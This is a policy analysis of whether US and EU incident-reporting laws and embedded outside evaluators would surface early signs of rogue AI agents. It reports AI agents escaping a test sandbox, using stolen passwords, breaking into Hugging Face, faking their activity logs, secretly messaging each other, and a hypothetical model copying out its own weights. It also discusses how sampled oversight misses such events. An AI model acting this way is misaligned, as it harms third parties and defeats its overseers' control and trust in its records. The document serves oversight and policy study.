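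In November 2025, the Commission proposed a single online entry point for incident reports as part of a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus. ENISA would run it, and companies could use it to meet their reporting duties under NIS2, data protection law and several other laws at once. The European Parliament and the member states had to agree to the package. A single entry point would save companies work and might persuade some to report sooner. But it would mainly pass reports on to national authorities, so it would not by itself make anyone responsible for comparing them.

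### Too many reports

The most common objection to broad reporting duties is that they flood agencies with reports of minor incidents. Companies commenting on CISA's proposal raised this concern about its definition, according to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements*. Participants in the June 2026 meetings raised it again. CISA did not promise to narrow the definition, but it repeatedly asked participants for exact wording and objective tests.

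Companies have an obvious interest in a narrower duty, but the objection is serious because CISA has been short of staff. Geller (2026) reports in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* that in September 2026 the agency was about to fill those vacancies while still finishing the rule.

As a rough calculation, suppose one in twenty of the 316,000 organisations files a report each year. CISA would receive about 15,800 reports, or 43 a day. If ten of them concerned a rogue model, that would be one in every 1,580. Suppose CISA also had a filter that flagged 80% of the reports about a rogue model and wrongly flagged 2% of the others. It would flag about 324 reports a year, or slightly less than one a day, and eight of them, about one in forty, would concern a rogue model.

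The volume of reports is manageable if such a filter exists, but nobody has shown that one does. Speed alone would not distinguish a rogue AI from criminals, who increasingly use AI agents too. The best filter would probably be a match between reports, such as two victims naming the same server. To find matches, CISA needs a few comparable facts from many companies more than it needs long descriptions of each company's defenses. Covering fewer companies would therefore do more harm than shortening the form.

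Fein and colleagues think CISA might narrow the required contents of reports, partly because participants in the meetings warned that collecting details of companies' systems and unrepaired weaknesses in one place would create a security risk. Such a collection would be very useful to a rogue model that broke into it.

Companies also complain that they have to report the same incident several times. A panel convened by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, heard that one incident at a utility can require reports to several agencies, each with its own deadline and definition, according to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*. CIRCIA lets a company skip the report to CISA if it has given another federal agency substantially the same information, but the 2024 proposal identified no existing duty that would qualify. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber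 Director, said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements (Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026)). Removing duplicates would save staff time without weakening early warning, if the other agency passes the report to CISA quickly.

Neither law requires companies to report the weakest signals. CISA's proposal excludes near misses and NIS2 makes reporting them voluntary, so most of the flood of reports that companies fear would concern ordinary break-ins with real effects. The early signs that a developer sees, such as an odd alert or a message from one agent to another, would mostly go unreported.

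### The three cases

In Case A, NIS2 might require a report, but CIRCIA probably would not. The forty extra agents cost the developer $60,000, far below the €500,000 threshold, and no data left the network. The strongest reason to report under NIS2 is that an intruder with an administrator's password could have severely disrupted the developer's services. But the developer would have to treat its own agents as suspected malicious intruders, and it could reply that they touched only research machines. The case for a CIRCIA report is weaker because nothing was disrupted and the developer lost no data. CISA's explanation of the test for unauthorised access also excludes a close parallel, an employee who gains administrator rights through a gap in the company's own controls. The developer would probably not report the incident to anyone.

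These laws would do the most good in Case B. The booking company provides an online service with Dutch customers, so it probably counts as a cloud provider under NIS2. A suspected malicious intruder copied its passwords, which is probably enough to require a report, even though forty minutes of slow pages and a $300,000 clean-up fall below the thresholds for reduced service and financial loss. If the company recognised the intrusion on the third day, an early warning would be due on the fourth. In the United States, the company could dispute whether the loss was "substantial" or whether slow pages were a disruption. CISA advises companies that are unsure to report anyway or to ask. If this company reported, its report would arrive by the sixth day.

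Both reports would describe a very fast, unidentified intruder. The developer would have filed no report, because nobody there has read its record of the agents' connections. Even after reading it, the developer might have no duty to report the attack, because CIRCIA covers incidents that a company itself experiences, and the NIS2 thresholds for cloud providers also mainly concern a provider's own services and data. The authorities would therefore be most likely to learn the truth from the victim's report. If it included the address the agents came from, an official could trace it to the developer and call, though neither law requires this.

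In Case C, both laws would very probably require the developer to report if it knew that its model's weights were gone. The weights are trade secrets, whose loss is significant under NIS2, and their theft would be a substantial loss of confidentiality under CIRCIA. But, as under the SEC's rule, staff who mistook the transfer for a backup wouldn't know they had anything to report. Most of the 2,000 shops are too small for either law to apply. CIRCIA would probably cover the payment company whatever its size, but false refund claims don't harm its computers, and the five cloud companies have lost only some rental fees. CISA and the European authorities could therefore receive no report while the copy was running on servers in three countries. A single report from the developer would let the authorities ask the cloud companies to search for customers running the stolen model.

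## Do the laws written for AI developers cover early signs?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require AI developers to report certain dangerous incidents, and the EU's AI Act contains a similar duty. Unlike securities and cybersecurity laws, these laws put the duty on the company whose model misbehaved, even if the model harmed only other people's computers, so they should be the best at bringing early signs to light. Their first serious test was the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI reported it to the EU, but Californian officials concluded that the state's law did not require a report.

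### What the three states require

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027, so neither applied when the agents escaped. The texts, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, apply to developers of "frontier models", which are models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. All three laws require these developers to report a "critical safety incident", which they define in the same way:

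- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or removes them, and a person dies or is hurt as a result
- a "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is hurt as a result
- a model deceives its developer to undermine the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test "designed to elicit this behavior", and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk"

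A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The law counts only certain kinds of incident, including a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
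| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Time to report | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a finding or a reasonable belief | 72 hours from a reasonable belief |
| If lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
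| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

New York and Illinois give developers less room for delay than California does. Their 72-hour deadline starts once the developer has learned enough to form a reasonable belief, so it can't gain time by putting off a formal finding. In all three states, the fines apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but face no fine if they don't.

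A report only has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) lists what officials would need to know after an incident like the one at Hugging Face: how hard the sandbox was to escape, how long detection took, and whether the developer had seen similar incidents before. To answer the last question, OpenAI would have had to report what it had seen in May and June, which it did not disclose until late August.

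The reports are exempt from public records requests, but a developer still has reason to fear that filing one could lead to legal action. In Illinois the report goes directly to the attorney general, the only official who can sue over violations of the law. The New York office that receives reports must consider forwarding them to the state's attorney general. None of these laws has an equivalent of CIRCIA's planned ban on using a report against the company in court.

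The fines are too small to outweigh that. In the earlier example, a confidential report costs a developer $10 million, and outsiders have a 30% chance of discovering an unreported incident. California's maximum fine therefore adds only $300,000 to the expected cost of staying silent. A developer that reports will probably do so because it wants a good reputation with officials or fears how a court would view concealment.

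The three laws also forbid developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. This is the closest the laws come to a rule against downplaying. California could have used it to examine OpenAI's claim on July 21 that its tests ran in a "highly isolated environment". But the rule exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and OpenAI could also argue that a statement about its test environment doesn't concern catastrophic risk.

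### Did OpenAI have to tell California?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face hurt nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so the break-in could count as a critical safety incident only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes. Arnold and Llerena examined each part of that description in July and found all of them uncertain.

They thought the agents might have been deceptive, since they had got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. Another reading was that the agents had simply used every available means to solve the task. At the time, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. The evidence for deception has since become stronger. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the independent investigation published in August found agents faking parts of their activity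 logs.

The law also excludes deception that a test was designed to bring out. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that this exclusion covers the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read it more narrowly, because OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking skill in a closed environment and, as far as they knew, nobody had designed it to provoke an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the text better, since lawmakers would not have needed the words "designed to elicit this behavior" if they had wanted to exclude everything that happens during a test. Some of the agents' secret communication also took place during training, which the exclusion doesn't mention.

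Arnold and Llerena considered the last requirement, materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to meet. Better hacking skills increase the harm an agent could do when it acts alone, but so do most improvements in AI, and this break-in fell far short of mass injury or $1 billion in damage.

The opposite case is reasonable, because the law's list of catastrophic incidents includes unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control, and the agents had done both. The test is whether the deception "demonstrates" a higher risk, so nobody has to be hurt first. But the law doesn't define how large an increase is material. Suppose a developer had put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 and now puts it at 2 in 10,000. The risk has doubled but is still tiny. The developer would decide whether that increase is material, and could honestly argue either way.

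An incident has to meet every part of the definition, so moderate doubts about each part can make it unlikely that the incident qualifies. If a lawyer thought there was a 70% chance that the agents' conduct was deceptive, an 80% chance that the exclusion for tests didn't apply and a 30% chance that the increase in risk was material, the chance of all three would be about 17%, assuming the doubts were independent. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer often can't settle these points without an investigation. Officials want reports partly to find out whether a model deceived anyone, but under these laws a developer doesn't have to report until it knows that.

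California's emergency office concluded that the break-in did not have to be reported. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, told a state hearing on August 10 that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The office later explained that lawmakers never meant SB 53 to cover all of an AI company's cybersecurity incidents. That describes the law fairly, but it leaves unclear which part of the definition the break-in failed to meet. Snow spoke sixteen days before OpenAI published its technical report, so he may not have known about the faked logs.

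The same reading of the law would also exclude the summer's other incidents. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover the break-ins by Anthropic's models, a similar case at Meta, or the German wiki incident. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". From January 1, 2027, the emergency office must produce a yearly anonymised summary of the incidents it has reviewed, which may show whether any developer has reported one.

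### OpenAI's call for a tougher law

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or under evaluation. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that developers would have to monitor these models for potential serious incidents. OpenAI defined such incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

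This would be a large improvement in one respect, because the word "could" covers near misses. But it would apply only where an outsider's security was at stake. It would not cover an agent that took over its own developer's servers, unless the developer saw that the agent might go on to attack someone else. It also would not cover agents that filled a stranger's wiki with messages, because anyone could edit the wiki.

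OpenAI's motives drew suspicion. It had supported SB 53 only after Governor Gavin Newsom signed it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes Darren Kimura, the chief executive of a company that sells AI control systems, who said stricter rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors by raising their costs. OpenAI had warned Newsom a year earlier that small companies often can't absorb such costs. Kimura also thought the new protections might be needed.

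California appears not to have amended the law. OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session, and at the end of November Fischer and Presta (2026) still wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies decide how, when and what to report after an AI breakout.

Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The law requires a yearly review, but only of the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The review need not cover the definition of "critical safety incident", which excluded the summer's incidents. New York's office has more flexibility because it can make rules and may consider additional reporting requirements. It could perhaps ask for early signs without a new law, though a developer might dispute how far that power goes.

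### What the EU requires

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk" to track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", together with possible corrective measures. The duty has applied since August 2025. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

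The Act defines a serious incident by its results. An AI system's failure must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This is a much lower bar than $1 billion or 50 casualties, and an agent that reads personal data could count as a breach of fundamental rights. But the failure must have "led" to the harm, so a near miss is not a serious incident under the AI Act. NIS2 also counts incidents that are capable of causing damage.

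The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in 2025, is better suited to early warning. Developers who sign this voluntary code use it to show that they comply with the Act. It sets a deadline for a first report, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved in an incident.

| What the model led to | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
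| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The five-day deadline matters most for a rogue model. It covers a model that copies its weights out of the developer's network, whether or not anyone has been hurt. The developer can't wait for proof that its model caused the breach, because it must report if it considers this reasonably likely. It must then send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

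Under the Code, signatories should also look for incidents in media reports, social media posts and research papers. Outside volunteers found the German wiki by searching the web, so a developer that searched carefully might have found it too. Reports of a serious incident should include any pattern of near misses connected with it. This might have led OpenAI to disclose its earlier sightings, but a near miss with no serious incident after it would stay unreported.

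OpenAI has signed the Code, but Meta declined to when it came out. A developer that hasn't signed must still obey Article 55 but isn't bound by these deadlines. Such a developer could argue that a hack with no serious harm doesn't meet the Act's own definition. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the Commission published a reporting template for serious incidents in November 2025, with guidance on what to include.

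The EU's penalties are far heavier than those in the American states. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with $2 billion in revenue could be fined $60 million, so at a 30% chance of discovery the expected fine is $18 million. That is more than the $10 million cost of a confidential report in the earlier example. The Commission can also fine a developer for supplying incomplete information. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, called the Act "fully enforced" and said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases.

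Article 73 sets a separate duty to report to national authorities about high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems, but this doesn't affect Article 55, the duty relevant to escaped agents.

### Does the Act reach a model that was never released?

The biggest doubt about Article 55 is whether it covers unreleased models. According to The Next Web, the duties begin once a developer places a model on the market. OpenAI has said that the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was a research model it never released. The Act's introduction supports the defence that Article 55 doesn't apply to such a model. It exempts a model that a company uses only for internal processes, as long as those processes aren't essential to a product and don't affect people's rights.

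A developer could lose that argument in two ways. Agents that steal passwords and read other people's data may well affect those people's rights, so the exemption might end as soon as the agents escape. The argument also fails for any model already on sale in Europe, and OpenAI named a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as part of the attack.

Lawyers disagree about what the EU AI Act covers (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. No court has ruled on the Act's reach. The uncertainty matters for early warning because developers test and use their most capable models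 internally before they sell them.

In October the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed that its AI Office had nonetheless sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays Euronews' report that the office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. So even where a duty to report is in doubt, the Commission can ask about an incident, but only if it has heard of it.

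### Which incident did OpenAI report?

OpenAI probably never reported the German wiki to the Commission, although several news stories in September suggested that it had. On September 7, two days after the company confirmed the incident, journalists asked Regnier about it. According to the Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), he answered that OpenAI had filed an incident report and that the two sides were in close touch. The Next Web, drawing on Reuters, took this to mean that OpenAI had reported the wiki, and noted that Regnier would not give the report's date.

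Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that OpenAI had notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face attack but not of the wiki. This account is more reliable because it treats the two incidents separately, whereas Regnier's answer, as the Brussels Times gives it, could refer to either one. If Euractiv is right, OpenAI told neither the AI Office nor the public about the wiki until outside researchers had published their findings.

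Euractiv's report focused on a third incident. Independent researchers had found that in May, OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, and looked for a way to exploit a newly discovered flaw. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the incident. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the claim about the flaw. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may read "serious incident" narrowly and report only its worst known case.

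That reading of the law is defensible. Nobody has shown that the wiki posts or the RubyGems visits caused serious harm, and posting to a wiki that anyone can edit is not a security breach. The Next Web points out that there is no obvious deadline for reporting a model that behaves in unintended ways without causing concrete damage. But early warnings should cover agents that hunt for flaws and share ways around their restrictions.

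The date of OpenAI's report matters because the law requires prompt reporting. OpenAI linked its agents to the activity at Hugging Face on July 20, so the Code's five-day deadline required a first report by July 25. If OpenAI met that deadline, the AI Office had the news six weeks before journalists asked about it. If the report arrived in September, the duty to report added nothing to what OpenAI had already told the public. If the wiki visits of June 21 had also been reportable, a fifteen-day deadline starting that day would have ended on July 6, five days before the agents first ran commands at Hugging Face.

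A prompt report to the AI Office would still have been OpenAI's own account, written before the company understood what had happened. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the EU system doesn't require an independent investigation of an incident.

### Cases A, B and C

In Case A, where agents use an administrator's password to start forty more agents, the developer would probably not have to report to anyone. Nobody was hurt, so the American laws would require a report only if the agents deceived the developer. The agents acted during training, which helps the case for reporting, but using a stolen password isn't clearly deception. The deception would be clear if the agents had also disguised their work as a scheduled job or altered the logs. Even then, the developer could deny that $60,000 of computing time shows any increase in catastrophic risk. In Europe,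 the developer could argue that no serious harm occurred, that no weights left the network and that the model was not yet on the market.

Case B resembles the Hugging Face break-in on a smaller scale. The booking company's $300,000 clean-up is 0.03% of the $1 billion in the American definition, so an official who thought the Hugging Face break-in fell short of that definition would think the same here. The Code of Practice covers this case much better, because it requires developers to report a cyberattack by their own model within five days, whereas NIS2 and CIRCIA mostly cover attacks on the reporting company. But the five days begin when the developer learns that its model was involved, and they haven't begun because nobody has read the record of the agents' connections. The booking company has no duty under any of these laws. The American laws let the public report a critical safety incident,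 but the company doesn't know that an AI developer is involved.

In Case C, the American definition oddly makes reporting depend on whether the model deceived its developer. Suppose the developer discovers that a copy of the model is running on rented servers and has taken $600,000 from small shops. The law covers stolen weights and loss of control only if someone is hurt, and the shops' losses are 0.06% of its $1 billion damage threshold. The developer would have to report the incident if the model had, for example, made the transfer look like a backup. If the model had simply copied itself out through an unguarded connection, the developer could argue that it need not tell the state.

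The part of SB 53 that protects employees who raise concerns uses a broader definition, under which stolen weights also count if they lead to property damage or loss. That wording would fit Case C, but Californian lawmakers did not use it for the duty to report.

The Code of Practice lists a model copying out its own weights as a reportable breach, so it handles Case C best. A developer that considered an escape reasonably likely would have five days to report it. But the staff in Case C still think the transfer is a backup, so even this deadline hasn't started.

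### Should a report have to wait for harm?

A duty to report that begins only after someone is injured can't provide early warning. None of the known escapes in 2026 hurt anyone, so the parts of the American definition that require death, injury or catastrophe would have produced no reports. Arnold and Llerena argue that officials would learn little they didn't already know from a law triggered only by massive damage or loss of life. Arnold and Llerena would also require reports of model theft and loss of control when no harm results.

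There are still serious arguments for a high bar. Injuries are much easier to recognise than deception, and it is unfair to fine a company for misjudging a vague standard. Staff who watch agents cheat every day might send an emergency office too many trivial cases. A lower bar would also make finding something worse for a developer, and so strengthen the temptation not to look. Legislators may also have had little political choice. Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, and a California State Assembly analysis describes SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor". SB 53's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, told KQED that he had worked to produce a meaningful bill that the governor would sign.

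Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident, and he is probably right. The bill would have required a report within 72 hours of any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Such incidents could involve a model's autonomous behaviour or the escape of its weights. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the risk had increased, but it could not have avoided reporting by arguing that its agents were bold but not deceptive.

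The worry about too many reports is weaker for AI developers than for the 316,000 organisations CIRCIA would cover. California says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If ten developers each reported 80 such events a year, an office would receive about 15 reports a week, each perhaps a few sentences long. Cost is a stronger objection to OpenAI's proposal, because monitoring every training run would cost a small company much more than sending a short notice.

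The present laws can also fairly be criticised as vague, because the only part of the American definition that doesn't require harm is the hardest to apply. Lawmakers could replace that part with events an engineer can recognise in a log, such as an agent using a password nobody gave it or reaching a network it had no permission to use. This would lower the threshold for reporting and make the duty clearer.

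Arnold and Llerena suggest ways to make a wider reporting duty less burdensome. A developer could send a brief notice at once and the details after it has dealt with the incident. Less urgent events could go into periodic reports, which companies might combine and anonymise. Such reports would help officials learn how often agents escape, but not find a particular intruder, since the booking company couldn't learn from an anonymous summary whose agents were in its systems. Arnold and Llerena also think that incidents like the one at Hugging Face may allow a slower timetable, but this underrates the danger to the next victim.

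The agents' takeover of OpenAI's software store, which responders found on July 5, illustrates why a short reporting deadline could matter. If a law had required a report of that event within 72 hours, the report would have been due on July 8, three days before the agents reached Hugging Face. Under California's fifteen-day deadline, it would have been due on July 20, a week after the break-in there ended.

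## What else would make warning signs harder to hide?

The reporting laws all rely on a company to notice an early sign and accept that it counts. Some checks don't depend on that. Outside investigators can read a developer's records, strangers can find traces on the open web, and employees can speak without permission. Lawmakers can also make honest reports less damaging to a company and misleading ones more damaging.

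### The inquiry at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let in three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI between July 29 and August 16. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

OpenAI let the researchers examine only the period from June 26 to July 13. That left out the first sighting of the agents' messages in late May and the attack on OpenAI's own research network on July 19. OpenAI said it chose June 26 because a model first gained administrator access to the internal software store that day. The researchers had agreed not to check this.

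The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six were about the agents: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test had encouraged the behaviour. METR had published a longer list the day before, and the agreement omitted three of its topics: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents might have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage and the quality of the company's investigation.

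These limits mattered more than anything OpenAI cut from the finished text. The researchers could establish what the agents did, but not who at OpenAI had known about earlier signs, or when. They also couldn't look for similar incidents. The public learned about the German wiki nine days after they published.

Their work on the questions they could ask is a good example to follow. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts that it had selected by keyword. When they noted in a draft that the set might be incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a broader set of nearly 1,200. To look for gaps, they took 100 random messages from the agents' message board and searched for the transcript behind each one. They concluded that their set covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the messages. Any auditor could use this check, because it compares the records a company hands over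 with a separate record of the same events.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but the researchers could describe the terms they worked under and say whether a redaction had affected their conclusions. They report that they lost nothing important to redactions, apart from a few exceptions marked in the text. They had more trouble with the volume of material, and relied on AI agents to read most of it. The agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them.

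They also admit that they worried a critical report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and that this worry influenced "judgment calls" about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but any investigator who needs a developer's invitation will have the same worry.

According to The Decoder, METR wants developers to log such incidents routinely, and independent researchers to lead or review the inquiries into the worst ones. METR had already documented 44 cases of agents from major developers acting against their users' intentions, breaking out of tests or faking results. A routine log might have helped OpenAI, because the leaders who handled the July takeover could have found the May sighting in it. But it would do little to prevent concealment unless outsiders could read it too.

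### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer before anything has visibly gone wrong, and may see an early warning sign as soon as the staff do. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and said their duties would include reporting incidents. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon made a similar pledge.

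Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI then sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026). Another person said that the information a developer most wants to protect can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk.

Two days after that story, Anthropic announced METR's access in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). On November 16, OpenAI announced access for four organisations, including Apollo Research and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. The terms of access differ a good deal.

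| Evaluator | Host | Access | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Employee-like, for six staff | Anthropic can redact non-public information |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six staff for four months, covering training, tests and internal use | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information; special rule for talks with employees |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks; OpenAI decides on requests for more | OpenAI can ask for redactions of non-public information; nothing on internal-only models |

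Boero (2026) points out in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but the power to redact them can matter almost as much. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were meant to remove information that could help other developers advance faster. That reason is plausible for a report on AI research, and a report on an escaped agent might need fewer cuts.

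METR's access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and it considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement was defensible because Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but only someone who had read both versions could have noticed the difference.

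Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI's terms bar Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Yet an internal model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack. If Transluce found signs of another such attack, it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive its unredacted findings, but not the public.

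The other restriction is that Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo would often have to rely on such conversations to find out who saw the alert and what they decided. Apollo may announce that OpenAI has refused to confirm a point. This right is valuable because a refusal is much harder to mistake for ignorance when outsiders know about it.

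OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This makes sense for a security flaw. But if assessors find that agents may have entered other companies' systems, those companies should not have to wait for publication to find out.

METR's assessment at OpenAI may be the most promising. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a plan for METR to study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), including failures that the company's own monitors may have missed. The fourth organisation, Goodfire, will instead work mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

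Even with broad access, an evaluator that reads only a sample of incident records can miss a serious incident, whatever its contract says. If it reads a random 5% of a developer's records in a year with 80 losses of control, it has about a 98% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.95⁸⁰), but only a 5% chance of seeing any particular one. It could show that agents often escape, but would probably miss the eleven days in Case A. To catch those, it would need a live feed of the most serious alerts, or a rule that staff must pass them on.

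Critics doubt that the evaluators are independent enough. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, close social ties to people at AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The staff shortage may ease, since METR said in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. The lack of permanent authority is the most serious problem, because a developer could withdraw access exactly when it had something to hide, although it would have to do so publicly and people would ask why.

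NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports a complaint that OpenAI's programme falls far short of Altman's promise. Transluce itself says its access is not "employee-like". GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends far more than a single six-week visit, including continuous assessment, detailed reports at least every quarter and a clear route for raising urgent concerns.

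The White House accord of September 29 may make outside scrutiny more common without making it much stricter. Developers who signed it pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies had agreed to hire auditors by December 31, a month before minimum standards for internal controls are due. The accord is voluntary, and OpenAI already presents its four assessors as meeting its commitments under it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged in September that no standards existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report it, and that nobody had settled who should pay them.

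### Searching from outside

The Nightingale researchers found the German wiki by searching the open web. They had no contract with OpenAI, so OpenAI could not choose their dates or redact their report. The agents had left plenty of public traces, because a page that other agents can read without a password is also open to everyone else.

This kind of search takes few resources and should continue, but it covers only a small part of the problem. It could not find the agents in Case A, which never leave the developer's network, or those in Case B, which read files on a private system. The copy in Case C leaves traces in the billing records of cloud and payment companies, which the search does not cover. Website owners also delete strange posts, as the wiki's moderator did, and many text-sharing sites automatically remove old posts.

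Someone searching for warning signs can often show that AI agents wrote something, but usually needs the developer to confirm whose agents they were. A developer could also train its models not to post in public, which would remove the traces but might not stop the behaviour.

### Employees who speak up

Employees can reveal that colleagues understood a warning and chose to say nothing, which no search or sample of records would find. The allegations about the German wiki came from people who talked to Reuters anonymously.

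California's SB 53 bars developers from punishing some employees for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a "specific and substantial danger" arising from catastrophic risk, or about a violation of SB 53. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to each person who reports through it.

SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer on weekend duty in Case A might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law covers any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the authorities, but early warning signs often don't involve a breach. SB 53 also doesn't protect people who go to the press, so it would not have helped the employees most likely to have been Reuters' sources.

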